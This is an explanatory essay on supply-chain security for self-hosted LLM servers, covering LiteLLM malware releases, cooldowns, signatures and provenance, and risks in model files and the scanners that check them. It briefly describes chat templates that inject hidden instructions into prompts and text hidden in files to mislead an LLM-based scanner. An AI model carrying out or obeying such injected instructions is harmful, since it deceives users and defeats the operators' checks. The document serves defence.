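Cal Paterson published the best-known objection to cooldowns, *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, on 13 April 2026, three weeks after the first LiteLLM attack. Paterson argues that people who wait are relying on "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" to install the malware first and suffer the theft so that somebody notices it. Paterson also considers cooldowns easy to bypass by accident, since one `pip install litellm` typed outside a project with a cooldown configured would have been enough in March.

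In carlana's forum thread named after the essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Woodruff agrees that people who wait are free-riding, but says they do so on companies that earn money by finding malware quickly. These companies scan new packages whether or not anybody has installed them. Woodruff cites Trivy and LiteLLM as attacks discovered by scanning rather than by victims.

The March malware in LiteLLM is a poor example of Woodruff's account, because McMahon, a user, found it only after the attackers made a mistake. Scanners might have found it later that day. The October attack fits the account better, since the security company Upwind reported it first. The claim that malware can be found without victims seems plausible but is not established.

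Paterson replies in the same thread that there are victims either way. When commercial users of LiteLLM wait two weeks and hobbyists don't, the hobbyists get hurt and nobody gains from it. An upload queue would let the scanners finish before anyone could install the package, and it would also warn the real developers. With a two-day queue and a notice to every maintainer, LiteLLM's engineers would probably have stopped the October release before anyone could install it.

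Debian, a Linux distribution, has similarly held new packages in its "unstable" collection for two to ten days before moving them to "testing", a practice that goes back decades. The community Ruby package server gem.coop offers an address that withholds new packages for 48 hours, according to Nesbitt's survey of cooldown tools.

Woodruff accepts that a queue would be the better design but doubts that registries can introduce one soon. Urgent fixes would have to skip it, and PyPI's staff would have to decide which ones qualify. Paterson suggests charging companies for a faster review, which would pay for some of that work. Packages in the paid review would still have to wait for the automatic scans to finish. According to Brockmeier, PyPI and similar registries had announced no plans for queues by late April 2026.

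The free-rider objection is a good reason for PyPI to change, but it gives the example company little reason to stop waiting. A company that installs every release immediately without examining it does little to help others discover malware. It could contribute more by testing new releases on an isolated machine with no real credentials and reporting anything suspicious.

### How long projects wait, and what their tools allow

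Evidence of actual practice comes mainly from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping dependencies current. Dependabot proposes each update as a pull request, a change that a developer can accept or reject. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers the 1,462 active repositories with a working Dependabot configuration among the 10,000 most-starred on GitHub. By the end of April 2026, ten months after the cooldown setting appeared, 135 of them (9%) had used it.

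Projects can choose separate delays for each package ecosystem, such as npm or pip. Tanaka and colleagues found 244 general delays, ranging from two to 42 days, and 157 of them (64%) were seven days. Projects rarely changed their delays later, and none gave up cooldowns altogether. All six increases raised a delay of three or four days to seven.

The popularity of seven days doesn't show that it is the best choice, as Tanaka and colleagues stress. In 43 of the 135 projects, a developer added the cooldown because a security linter, a program that checks configuration files, had issued a warning. Nesbitt notes that one such linter, zizmor, by default flags any cooldown shorter than seven days. Some of these developers probably added the cooldown just to clear the warning, without weighing the risks.

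The adoption figure is already out of date. On 14 July 2026, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day wait for every project that doesn't choose otherwise. Security updates still open immediately.

Current support in the tools that matter most for a self-hosted system is as follows:

| Tool | Setting for seven days | Available since |
|---|---|---|
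| pip | `uploaded-prior-to = P7D` | Version 26.1, April 2026 |
| uv | `exclude-newer = "7 days"` | Version 0.9.17, December 2025 |
| Dependabot, for Python packages and container images | `default-days: 7` under `cooldown` | July 2025, with Docker support added later |

Larson (2026), the Python Software Foundation's security developer, shows how to put the pip setting into the user's configuration file. The setting then applies to every installation by that user, including the hasty `pip install` that worried Paterson. Another account on the same machine needs its own setting.

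uv has some peculiarities that an operator should know about. Its cooldown covers packages from a registry but not those installed directly from a Git repository. If a registry doesn't publish upload times, uv treats all its packages as unavailable, so a company with an internal registry may have to exempt it. uv also saves the cutoff time in the lock file and moves it forward only when somebody requests new versions.

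Updates to container images, which the example company uses for its main programs, are harder to delay. Nesbitt's survey lists no cooldown for Docker's `pull` command. A pip cooldown on the server doesn't help, because the publisher already chose the image's packages when building it. The company can pin each image in a file on GitHub and let Dependabot propose newer ones after the wait. GitHub (2025) extended Dependabot's cooldown to Helm, which packages applications for Kubernetes, in July 2025. An updater that installs whatever `latest` points to would bypass both the pin and the wait.

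Release dates can be unreliable too. Dependabot measures the age of GitHub Actions, the components of automated builds, from the date of the commit behind a tag. Nesbitt points out that a version tagged 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day cooldown. Teams that build their own images should therefore identify these components by commit ID, which an attacker cannot redirect the way TeamPCP redirected Trivy's tags.

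### What seven days are worth

Let q be the chance that a new release is malicious, and S(d) the share of malicious releases that nobody has detected after d days. Waiting d days before installing lowers the chance of installing undetected malware from q to q × S(d).

The cost depends on h, the daily chance that an attacker exploits a flaw which the new release would have repaired. Over d days, the chance of at least one successful attack is

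1 − (1 − h)^d

This example assumes that one release in 10,000 is malicious (q = 0.0001), that a fifth of malicious releases remain undetected after a week (S(7) = 0.2), and that the daily risk is 2% (h = 0.02). Only S(7) has any basis in data, because eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined were detected within a week. The other two values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a server like the company's.

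Waiting seven days then lowers the chance of installing malware by 0.008 percentage points, from 0.01% to 0.002%, but adds a 13.2% chance of exploitation, so the company should install this release at once. If the release repairs no flaw, h is zero and waiting adds no security risk, so the company should wait.

The two kinds of damage are seldom equal. A flaw in the chat page might expose some conversations, whereas a malicious gateway release steals every key and forces the company to rebuild the server. With M as the loss from a malicious release and E as the loss from an exploited flaw, waiting is better if

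M × q × (1 − S(d)) > E × [1 − (1 − h)^d]

The last column below gives the ratio of M to E above which a seven-day wait pays, with q and S(7) as before:

| Daily risk from the unfixed flaw | Added chance of exploitation in seven days | Waiting pays if malware does more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.9 times the damage |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 9 times |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 87 times |
| 2% | 13.2% | about 1,650 times |

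LiteLLM had three malicious releases in 2026, so a rate of one malicious release in 10,000 may be too optimistic for that package. But even if the rate were one in 100, waiting a week would reduce the risk of installing a malicious release by only 0.8 percentage points. If an unpatched flaw carries a 2% daily risk of attack, the same wait would add a 13.2% risk.

The daily risk makes much more difference, and it depends heavily on who can reach the program. A gateway open to the internet may face attacks within hours of an advisory. If only the company's chat application can connect to it, h might be a thousand times lower, while q stays the same because the malware arrives through the company's own update. Internal systems can therefore use longer cooldowns than public ones.

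Delaying a routine release can still add risk, because the release may contain an unannounced security fix, as Ollama's 0.17.1 did. Suppose that one routine release in 100 contains such a fix, for a flaw with a daily risk of 0.1%. Waiting a week would then add an average of 0.007 percentage points of risk, almost as much as the 0.008 points it saves. With these numbers, the case for delaying routine updates depends on malware doing more damage than an ordinary flaw. Malware probably would do more damage on a gateway full of keys, but this is less obvious for a program with no secrets and no route to other machines.

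The calculation also supports fairly short waits. If most malware on popular packages is discovered within hours, the first day of waiting brings most of the benefit, while the risk from delaying updates keeps growing. At a daily risk of 2%, the cumulative risk is 2% after one day, 5.9% after three and 13.2% after seven. GitHub chose three days for a similar reason, to cover the period in which most attacks are discovered without delaying updates unnecessarily.

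### When an attacker calls malware a security fix

The resulting rule is to wait before installing routine releases but install security fixes at once. An attacker can exploit this by describing a malicious release as a security fix, hoping that people skip the wait. insanitybit suggests that the attacker could also obtain a CVE number for an older version of the package, so that update tools treat the malicious release as urgent.

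Dependabot bases security updates on GitHub's advisory database, so an attacker would need a false advisory in that database to trigger one. A false claim in the release notes wouldn't be enough. Brockmeier's readers disagreed about how difficult this would be. One pointed out that anyone can issue a CVE, and another replied that an attacker would hardly want to draw that much attention to malware. The second argument seems stronger, since a new advisory makes people study the code it describes. GitHub also took almost four days to add LiteLLM's genuine April advisory to its global database, longer than any of LiteLLM's malicious releases stayed available.

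A false security advisory is more likely to persuade a person to skip the cooldown than to make Dependabot skip it. The October attacker controlled LiteLLM's repositories and could probably have published a convincing advisory there. An administrator used to that month's frequent fixes might well have overridden the cooldown by hand.

Installing security fixes immediately is still the better rule, even though an attacker could disguise malware as one. With a 2% daily risk of exploitation, waiting a week would reduce expected damage only if more than 16% of all announced security fixes were malicious. If malware did ten times as much damage, the threshold would be 1.6%. Nothing in the incidents of 2026 suggests a share close to that. A few minutes of checking are still worthwhile. A fake fix repairs nothing, so an operator who recognises and skips one avoids the malware without any extra risk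 of exploitation.

The operator can look for confirmation from somebody who doesn't depend on the project's accounts, such as the researcher who found the flaw. Installing the version named in the advisory instead of the newest one also helps. That version may already be old enough to pass the cooldown, as LiteLLM's April fix was when GitHub listed the flaw. However, customers who hadn't used LiteLLM's private registry needed an exception to the cooldown for the enterprise flaw in October.

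An exception to the waiting period should cover only one update. uv lets an operator exempt a package completely, but if nobody removes the exemption, the next malicious version of that package will arrive without any delay. uv also accepts a fixed cutoff date for a single package. A date just after the fix was uploaded would allow the fix and exclude everything published later. If the operator forgot to remove that date, the package would fall behind on updates, which a vulnerability scanner can detect, but new malicious releases would still be excluded.

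## What hashes, signatures and build records prove

Before running a new version, an operator can check where the file came from. People call such a file "verified", but the word covers several different claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | A matching hash | Who made the original |
| A particular person, company or program approved it | A signature | Whether the signer knew what was in it |
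| A particular process built it from particular source code | Provenance, a verifiable record of the build | Whether that source code is safe |
| It is harmless | None of these | |

Even a genuine release can do damage. LiteLLM's page *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* describes a fault in version 1.100.0 that made a customer's gateways run out of memory dozens of times in September 2026, with one process growing to 61 GB.

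The best evidence that a file is harmless is a competent person's examination of it, and a hash can show that an operator's copy is the file that was examined. After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers checked the last 20 versions by hand and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed them, according to *Security Townhall Updates*. Dholakia and Jaffer published the hashes of the audited versions so operators could check their copies against them. But the reviewers were looking for signs of tampering, and version 1.82.6 still had the database flaw that attackers used in April.

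### How a hash check works

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns a file of any size into a value of 64 hexadecimal digits, called a hash. The installer computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with one recorded earlier. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match shows that the download is identical to the file originally hashed.

A hash check is only as reliable as the source of the recorded hash. A Python package contains a list of its files and their hashes, but whoever builds a malicious package can also build a matching list. StepSecurity found that the list in LiteLLM 1.82.8 included the malicious startup file with a correct hash. A hash in a lock file from the previous week is much stronger evidence, because the attacker cannot change it.

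Hashes can also identify known malware. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) advises operators to compare their container images with the published digest of the malicious one. A match confirms that an image is malicious, but an image that doesn't match could still be compromised. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* shows that the digest belongs to the standard image and that the attacker also published two variants on GitHub's registry.

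### Signatures with a stored key

A signature requires a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign a container image, the publisher's software computes the image's digest and uses the private key to produce a signature for it. The operator's software computes the digest again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. Only someone with the private key could have produced a signature that passes this check.

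After March, LiteLLM's developers began signing their images with a tool called cosign so that users could "independently verify they came from us" (Dholakia, *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*). Operators got the public key from the project's source repository. LiteLLM recommended fetching it by commit ID, which always refers to the same content. Fetching it by release tag was more convenient, but a tag can be moved unless the repository's rules prevent it. An attacker with the organisation owner's token could have turned those rules off and substituted another key.

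A signature also doesn't show that a version is current. Someone who controls what a server downloads could supply an old release with a known flaw, and its genuine signature would still pass. The operator has to check the version as well.

### Signatures without a stored key

A thief who copies a private key can sign files anywhere until operators stop accepting that key. Keyless signing avoids this by using a new key for each signature:

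1. The build job asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived statement that names the repository, workflow and branch in which the job is running. A workflow is a file of instructions for an automated build.
2. The job creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to a certificate authority run by Sigstore, an open-source project. The authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that connects the key to the identity.
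3. The job signs the image's digest and discards the private key.
4. The signing tool enters the signature in a public log, which nobody can quietly rewrite. The entry shows that the job signed while the certificate was valid.
5. The operator's software checks the digest, signature, certificate and log entry, then compares the identity in the certificate with the one the operator expects.

An operator who accepts any identity in the last step would accept an image signed by anyone with a GitHub account.

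Publishers can also monitor the log. If it shows a release that nobody planned, they know that somebody else has used their workflow.

### Build attestations on PyPI

PyPI's Trusted Publishing uses the same identity tokens. A project registers the workflow that may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, PyPI checks the token from GitHub and issues an upload credential that expires within minutes. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the attackers used a stored PyPI token in March.

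The workflow can also upload an attestation, a signed statement that links each package's hash to the workflow that published it. PyPI checks that the attestation matches the file and the registered workflow, then displays it. An ordinary `pip install` checks the hash but not the attestation, so an operator needs another tool to verify the attestation.

Trusted Publishing prevents one kind of theft, but an attacker with a compromised developer account can still use it to publish a malicious package. The October attacker did this by using developers' accounts to run the registered pipeline. Advocates sometimes overstate the protection. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* claims that Trusted Publishing stops anyone from publishing a malicious package through a compromised developer account.

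A fuller build record would name the source repository and commit as well as the workflow. At the higher levels of SLSA, a framework for such records, the build platform writes the record, so a project's own build steps cannot falsify it. LiteLLM announced after March that it was adding SLSA provenance to its pipeline.

### Testing the checks on LiteLLM's malicious releases

KIberblick reports that the October attacker made LiteLLM's genuine pipeline fetch its code from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`. The March releases had not gone through the pipeline.

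LiteLLM did not use keyless signing at either time, and an operator could not necessarily have obtained a full build record. The answers about those two checks are therefore what would probably have happened:

| Check | 1.82.8 (March) | 1.107.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| The file matches the hash on PyPI | Passes | Passes |
| The container image has a valid signature | No malicious image existed | Passes |
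| A keyless signature names LiteLLM's release workflow | Would fail | Would pass |
| LiteLLM's public repository has a tag for this version | Fails | Passes |
| The contents match LiteLLM's public source code | Fails | Fails |
| A build record names the expected source repository | Would fail | Would fail, if the record names the repository actually used |

The March releases were easier to recognise. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* notes that they had no matching release tags on GitHub. An operator could have discovered this in a minute without any cryptography. A missing tag isn't conclusive, though, because projects sometimes publish a package before they add the tag.

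For 1.107.0, only the two source-code checks would have helped. A policy could require LiteLLM packages to come from `BerriAI/litellm`. A program that compares the two names would detect the hyphen in the other one, which a person might overlook.

Such a policy works only if the build record shows where the code came from. A keyless certificate names the repository where the workflow runs. LiteLLM runs its release workflow in a separate repository, `project-releaser`, which keeps release credentials away from test code. But the certificate therefore names `project-releaser` whichever repository the code came from. The policy also has to be outside the publisher's control, on the operator's machine or at the registry, because the October attacker turned off the rules in LiteLLM's own repositories.

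Comparing a package with the public source doesn't depend on the publisher's records, but it takes work. Singh compared every file in the source package of 1.107.0 with LiteLLM's public code. The package did not match the commit its release tag pointed to, where even the version number was different (1.108.0). It matched a later commit, apart from five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in genuine releases. The fifth file had one extra line that made the build tool include the folder with the malware.

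A rule requiring every file to match would therefore have rejected genuine LiteLLM releases too. Operators who see that alarm every week will start ignoring it. The check would become practical if the developers stopped editing files during the build, or published the edits so that a program could allow for them.

### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October, two days after the malicious release. The attacker had collected secrets from the company's build jobs, and the developers had to assume that the signing key was among them. A week later, according to LiteLLM, GitHub showed the commit with the new key as verified, and the company published the key's fingerprint, a short value used to check that a key is the right one.

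Operators also had to replace the key on their servers. The signature on the malicious image remains valid under the old key, so a server that still accepts that key would accept the image from a mirror or backup.

On 15 November the company announced that it had moved to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. An attacker can no longer copy a key and sign images elsewhere. But the change would probably not have stopped the October release, because that attacker used the company's own workflow. The verification command in the notes for 1.114.0-dev.1, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), checks that a particular workflow on the main branch of `project-releaser` signed the image, but does not check where the code came from.

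The certificate also records the exact commit of the workflow, so an operator can make the check stricter by accepting only a commit they have reviewed. The check would then fail as soon as an attacker edited the workflow, but it would also fail after every legitimate edit, and somebody would have to read the changes. This seems worth the effort for a company with hundreds of gateways, but probably not for one with a single server.

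If an administrator verifies `latest` and then pulls `latest`, the tag may have moved to a different image in between. Cosign reports the digest of the image it checked, and the administrator should install that digest.

### The updater in Ollama for Windows

An automatic updater downloads programs and runs them without asking anyone, so it needs these checks more than a careful administrator does. On 27 January 2026, the security company Striga reported two flaws in the updater of Ollama for Windows. The flaws were still unfixed when they became public 90 days later.

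One flaw, CVE-2026-42248, was that the Windows updater's signature check approved every download. The ThreatRoad newsletter notes that the macOS version did validate its updates. The other flaw, CVE-2026-42249, was that the updater used text from the server's reply to decide where to save the file, so a hostile server could place a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login.

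A program saved there could survive reinstalling Ollama because it was outside Ollama's folder. The attacker first had to control what the updater received, for example by interfering with the network connection, so they could not attack just any Windows machine on the internet. Both flaws have a severity score of 7.7.

The fix for the signature flaw is to check each download against a publisher identity built into the installed program and refuse to run anything that fails. The other fix is to choose the file's location without using text from the server. Neither fix would protect users from a malicious release that Ollama's own developers had signed.

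The CyberSec Guru, in *Critical Ollama Vulnerabilities*, advises Windows users to turn off automatic updates until Ollama verifies signatures. Current versions very probably include the fix that Ollama's developers wrote in May, but this doesn't confirm that both flaws are gone. Operators should look for a release that Ollama or the CVE records list as fixing both. Until they find one, they can download the installer from Ollama's site and check its digital signature in the Windows file properties. With automatic updates off, they also have to check for new versions themselves.

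The example company's server has a similar gap. By default, Docker checks that an image matches the digest from the registry, but not who signed it. An updater that pulls `latest` works the same way.

### Signing a model

A signature that covered only a model's weights would let someone replace the chat template unnoticed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing the whole model folder. The signing tool hashes each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest, using a stored key or keyless signing, and saves the result as one small file next to the model.

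To verify the model, the operator's software checks the signature on the manifest and recomputes every file's hash. The check fails if any file is changed, missing or unexpected. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in two bytes each takes up 140 GB. If it is divided into 30 files, the hashes take up less than a kilobyte. Reading and hashing all the weights at one gigabyte per second takes a little over two minutes, so the company could do it whenever it installs a new revision.

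OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025, and NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue that year. There seems to be no public count of the publishers and hubs that use the specification in 2026, so an operator should not assume that a model is signed.

If a model has no signature, the company can create a manifest after testing the model and sign it with its own key. The server can then refuse to load files that don't match the manifest. This shows that the files are the ones the company tested, but not who made the model.

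Signatures are less useful for derived models. A quantized copy contains different numbers, so the original publisher's signature doesn't cover it. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing build records, including SLSA, cannot represent how models descend from several parents across organisations. This seems too strong, since a record can list several inputs. The larger problem is that somebody has to disclose those inputs, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

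### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets exactly the same file. Several independent parties can then build a release and compare hashes. An attacker who controls the publisher's pipeline can sign a malicious file, but cannot make other people's builds match it. A rebuild of LiteLLM 1.107.0 from the official source would have lacked the malicious files. The undocumented edits that complicated Singh's comparison would also have caused mismatches between genuine releases and their rebuilds.

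Ordinary programs often fail to reproduce for trivial reasons, such as a build date in the file or a different order of files in an archive. Developers can remove these one by one. GPU software adds harder problems:

- A project may publish separate builds for several versions of CUDA and PyTorch, and each can take hours on a large machine.
- Some of the compilers and libraries are closed. An independent builder can use the same version but cannot inspect it.
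- Some programs compile kernels on the operator's own machine when they first run, and may choose among them by measuring which is fastest. No published hash covers that code.

Training is even harder to reproduce, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds numbers in thousands of parallel threads, and the order can vary between runs. The differences are tiny at first but grow over many training steps, until two runs of the same procedure produce different weights.

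Developers can force a fixed order, but this is usually slower. An outsider would still need the same kind of hardware, the complete training data and enough money to train the model again. A publisher's statement about how it trained a large model therefore remains unverified, even with a valid signature.

Later processing is easier to manage. Cesarano and Monperrus note that converting the same model to another file format typically produces an identical file each time. An operator who needs a different format can download the signed original and convert it in-house instead of trusting a copy converted by a stranger.

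## Model files that can run code or change behaviour

To convert a model, an operator first has to load it, and in some formats loading a file is enough to run code that somebody put there. Downloading a new version of such a model is therefore much like installing software. The risk depends on the format:

| What the operator downloads | What can go wrong | Safe setting | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
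| Pickle file | The file runs commands while loading | PyTorch's restricted loader, in a current version | New flaws in the restricted loader |
| Safetensors file | Little, unless the program that reads it has a flaw | Accept no other format for weights | What the numbers make the model do, and the other files in the folder |
| GGUF file | False sizes exploit a flaw in the parser, or the chat template alters every prompt | A current parser and a template that somebody has read | What the numbers make the model do |
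| Python code in the model's repository | Anything a program on the server could do | Leave remote code switched off | Models that need the code will not load |

### How a pickle file runs code

PyTorch's older model files, which often end in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth`, use pickle, the Python format behind the ShadowMQ flaws. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order. Most do routine work, such as putting numbers into a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three operations that matter for security: importing a function, calling it, and changing an existing object.

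A genuine model may need all three operations to rebuild its layers. An attacker can use them to import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command of their choice. The command runs before the model answers any questions, and the model may work normally afterwards.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI. An operator who refuses pickle files can still use most popular models.

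### CVE-2025-32434: a flaw in the safe mode

PyTorch has a restricted loader, which developers switch on with `weights_only=True`. It allows only a short list of functions, enough to rebuild plain tensors. It has been the default since version 2.6. That change stopped some older files from loading, including those that contain a whole model object instead of just its weights. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki warned of this and told users to set `weights_only=False` for these files. That setting brings back the full risk, so it makes sense only for a file whose origin the operator trusts.

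In April 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) disclosed that a malicious file could run commands even with the restricted loader switched on. Ji'an Zhou found the flaw, which affected every PyTorch version before 2.6.0. PyTorch's documentation had described the restricted loader as safe, so a careful operator on version 2.5 might have switched it on everywhere and still been vulnerable. The operator could fix the flaw only by updating PyTorch.

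Zhou then found another flaw in the same loader. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader did not properly check some instructions or verify that the declared amount of data matched the amount in the file. A malicious file could therefore corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed this in January 2026, so operators who had moved to 2.6.0 to escape the first flaw had to update again. Ollama's developers had made a similar mistake with GGUF files.

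Some PyTorch users may not have heard about CVE-2026-24747. The advisory names the affected Python package as `pytorch`, but the package on PyPI is called `torch`, so a scanner that relied on this entry alone would have found no match. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists its PyTorch 2.6.0 package as vulnerable, so installing PyTorch through the system's package manager did not solve the problem either.

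*B614*, a rule in the Python security checker Bandit, presents the restricted loader (`weights_only=True`) as a safe alternative to ordinary loading. PyTorch uses this loader by default, but its *torch.load* documentation still warns, "Never load data from an untrusted source." That warning is the better guide because the loader had two serious flaws in less than a year.

### What safetensors and GGUF leave open

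A safetensors file contains the model's numbers and, for each tensor, its name, shape, number type and where it starts in the file. It has no instructions for importing or calling functions. The program that reads the file can still have bugs, but it has far less to interpret than a pickle loader does. Many repositories offer the same model in both formats, so the operator should set the loading software to accept only safetensors. Otherwise the software may load the pickle file when the safetensors file is missing.

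The format does not protect against backdoors in the weights. It also covers only the weights, and the same folder can contain a harmful chat template or Python code.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors is also risky, because the converter has to open the pickle file. The Hacker News reported that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a way to hijack Hugging Face's conversion service by submitting a malicious model. An attacker could then have proposed changes to any repository on the platform while posing as the conversion bot. An operator who has to convert a file should do it on an isolated machine with no credentials or network connection, and keep only the converted file.

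GGUF also stores data instead of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, but it puts the model's settings, the tokenizer and usually the chat template in the same file as the weights. A flaw in the program that reads this file can be serious, as the Ollama memory leak showed.

The template is a short text in a template language with conditions and loops, and the inference server runs it to build each prompt. Well-designed software prevents the template from opening files or running commands, but it can still add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to those that contain a particular word. Users see their own messages and the answers, but not the finished prompt. Because a template is short enough to read, the example company can compare the template in a new version with the previous one and have its server use a copy that somebody has checked.

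### Code from the model's repository

A model with an unusual design may need Python code from its own repository. The loading software runs this code only if the operator turns on a setting usually called `trust_remote_code`. The code then has the same access to files, keys and the network as the server. Storing the weights as safetensors does not restrict that access.

The setting also applies to code that the publisher has not written yet. If the operator switches it on and identifies the model only by name, the server will run whatever code the repository contains at the next restart. The safest choice is a model that the inference server supports without extra code. If the company needs the extra code, somebody should read it, pin the commit they read, and run the server in a container that holds no keys.

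Before version 2.11, PyTorch's download function, `torch.hub`, ran code from untrusted repositories by default and only printed a warning, according to the *pypi torch 2.11.0* release notes. It now asks for confirmation unless the repository is on a trusted list. This helps when someone is there to respond, but on a server that starts unattended, an administrator has to give approval in advance and can easily forget about it afterwards.

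### Malicious models on public hubs

According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers disclosed in February 2024 that roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face contained code that ran on any machine that loaded them. Later searches have been larger. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned there. They continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164.

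Most of these were probably demonstrations or tests. Ali and Case describe only four of the 146 as real-world malware. One of the four claimed to be a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model, but its weights file was 10 kilobytes instead of the expected 300 megabytes or so. Loading it gave the attacker a command line on the user's machine. None of Hugging Face's scanners flagged the model in the three days it was online, and it had 108 downloads by the time Ali and Case detected it.

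The download count is a poor measure of the number of victims. Another of the four had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, which suggests that automated programs fetched most of the copies. Nobody knows how many people loaded either file.

Malware of this kind tends to come from unknown accounts that upload imitations of popular models, so an operator who uses well-known models from their original publishers is unlikely to encounter it. The risk is greater for operators who try dozens of obscure variants or let a program choose and download models automatically.

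### Why scanners disagree

Hugging Face and many companies scan model files before anyone loads them. Most scanners are static, meaning they read a file without running it. They look for functions that are on a list of dangerous ones or missing from a list of safe ones. Ali and Case tested four static scanners on the 41 malicious models. Qin and colleagues tested three of those scanners and their own, DITTO, on a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious pickle files.

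| Scanner | Found among the 41 models | Benchmark: files it could scan | Benchmark: malicious files missed | Benchmark: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

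The last two columns count only files that the scanner could read. PickleScan's 0% therefore excludes seven malicious files that none of the three existing scanners could read because of how they were packaged. An operator should treat a file that a scanner cannot read as having failed the scan.

One general reason scanners miss harmful code is the way it is packaged. Machine-learning frameworks can open pickle data inside several kinds of archive and compressed file, including old ones that hardly anyone uses, and scanners do not support all of them. The false Qwen2 model used one of these old archive types. Ali and Case tested ten ways of delivering the same harmful code, mostly by changing the packaging, and the best static scanner detected five.

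Scanners that rely on lists of dangerous functions can also miss attacks, because Python and its common libraries offer many ways to run a command or open a network connection, and an attacker needs only one that isn't listed. Qin and colleagues also found that a file can change a lookup table while loading, so that a harmless-looking code number later refers to a dangerous function. ModelScan read both of their test files and reported no problem.

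Longer lists of flagged functions produce more false alarms, because genuine models use some of the same functions. For example, many versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, use a general Python function called `getattr` to find one of their own components. An attacker could use the same function to reach harmful code. Among the popular models that Qin and colleagues examined, all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were benign.

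People who receive many false warnings soon stop reading them. Because malicious files are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real finds. If one pickle file in 1,000 were malicious, then at the rates in the table, PickleScan would raise about 287 false alarms for each real find, ModelScan about 53 and DITTO about 7. When Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 models, they got 565 warnings, of which 8 were justified.

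Published detection rates also depend on how researchers run the tools. Ali and Case tested Fickling on an older collection of 84 malicious files, and it found two. Qin and colleagues took 83 of their 92 malicious files from the same collection, and in their test Fickling missed hardly any. Ali and Case say Fickling did poorly in their test because it could not read PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions. A company that relies on a scanner should therefore try it in its own setup, with a harmless test file in each format the company uses.

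### Scanners that watch or interpret the model

Ali and Case's scanner, ModelShield, loads the model in isolation, gives it an artificial input and records any requests to the operating system. It then checks those requests for harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and sending its contents over the network. Unusual packaging doesn't help an attacker avoid detection, because the framework unpacks the file as it normally would. Half of the scans took less than 12.3 seconds.

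ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 benign models, but it found only 47 of the 84 malicious files in the older collection. In 23 of the 37 misses, the code ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message. Among the rest, four did not run properly because they needed Windows, and five because they needed Python packages that were missing. Ali and Case emphasise that none of the 37 was a classification error, but that distinction matters little to an operator whose server has the missing package. An attacker could also write code that waits for a certain date or question.

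Ali and Case compiled the set of 41 models from ModelShield's own detections, so it can't be used to measure how much ModelShield misses. The eight justified warnings from the static scanners are a better test. ModelShield had found five of them and missed three, so the true number of malicious models was probably higher than 41.

DITTO follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the instructions look like normal loading. Its low error rates depend on which language model it uses. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it found all 92 malicious files, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24, most of them harmless demonstrations. Attackers could also hide text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still detected the attack, but one test is too little evidence to rule out the risk.

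Operators also have to keep the scanner up to date. The Hacker News' *PyTorch* page lists three critical flaws in PickleScan, disclosed in December 2025, that let malicious models pass its checks.

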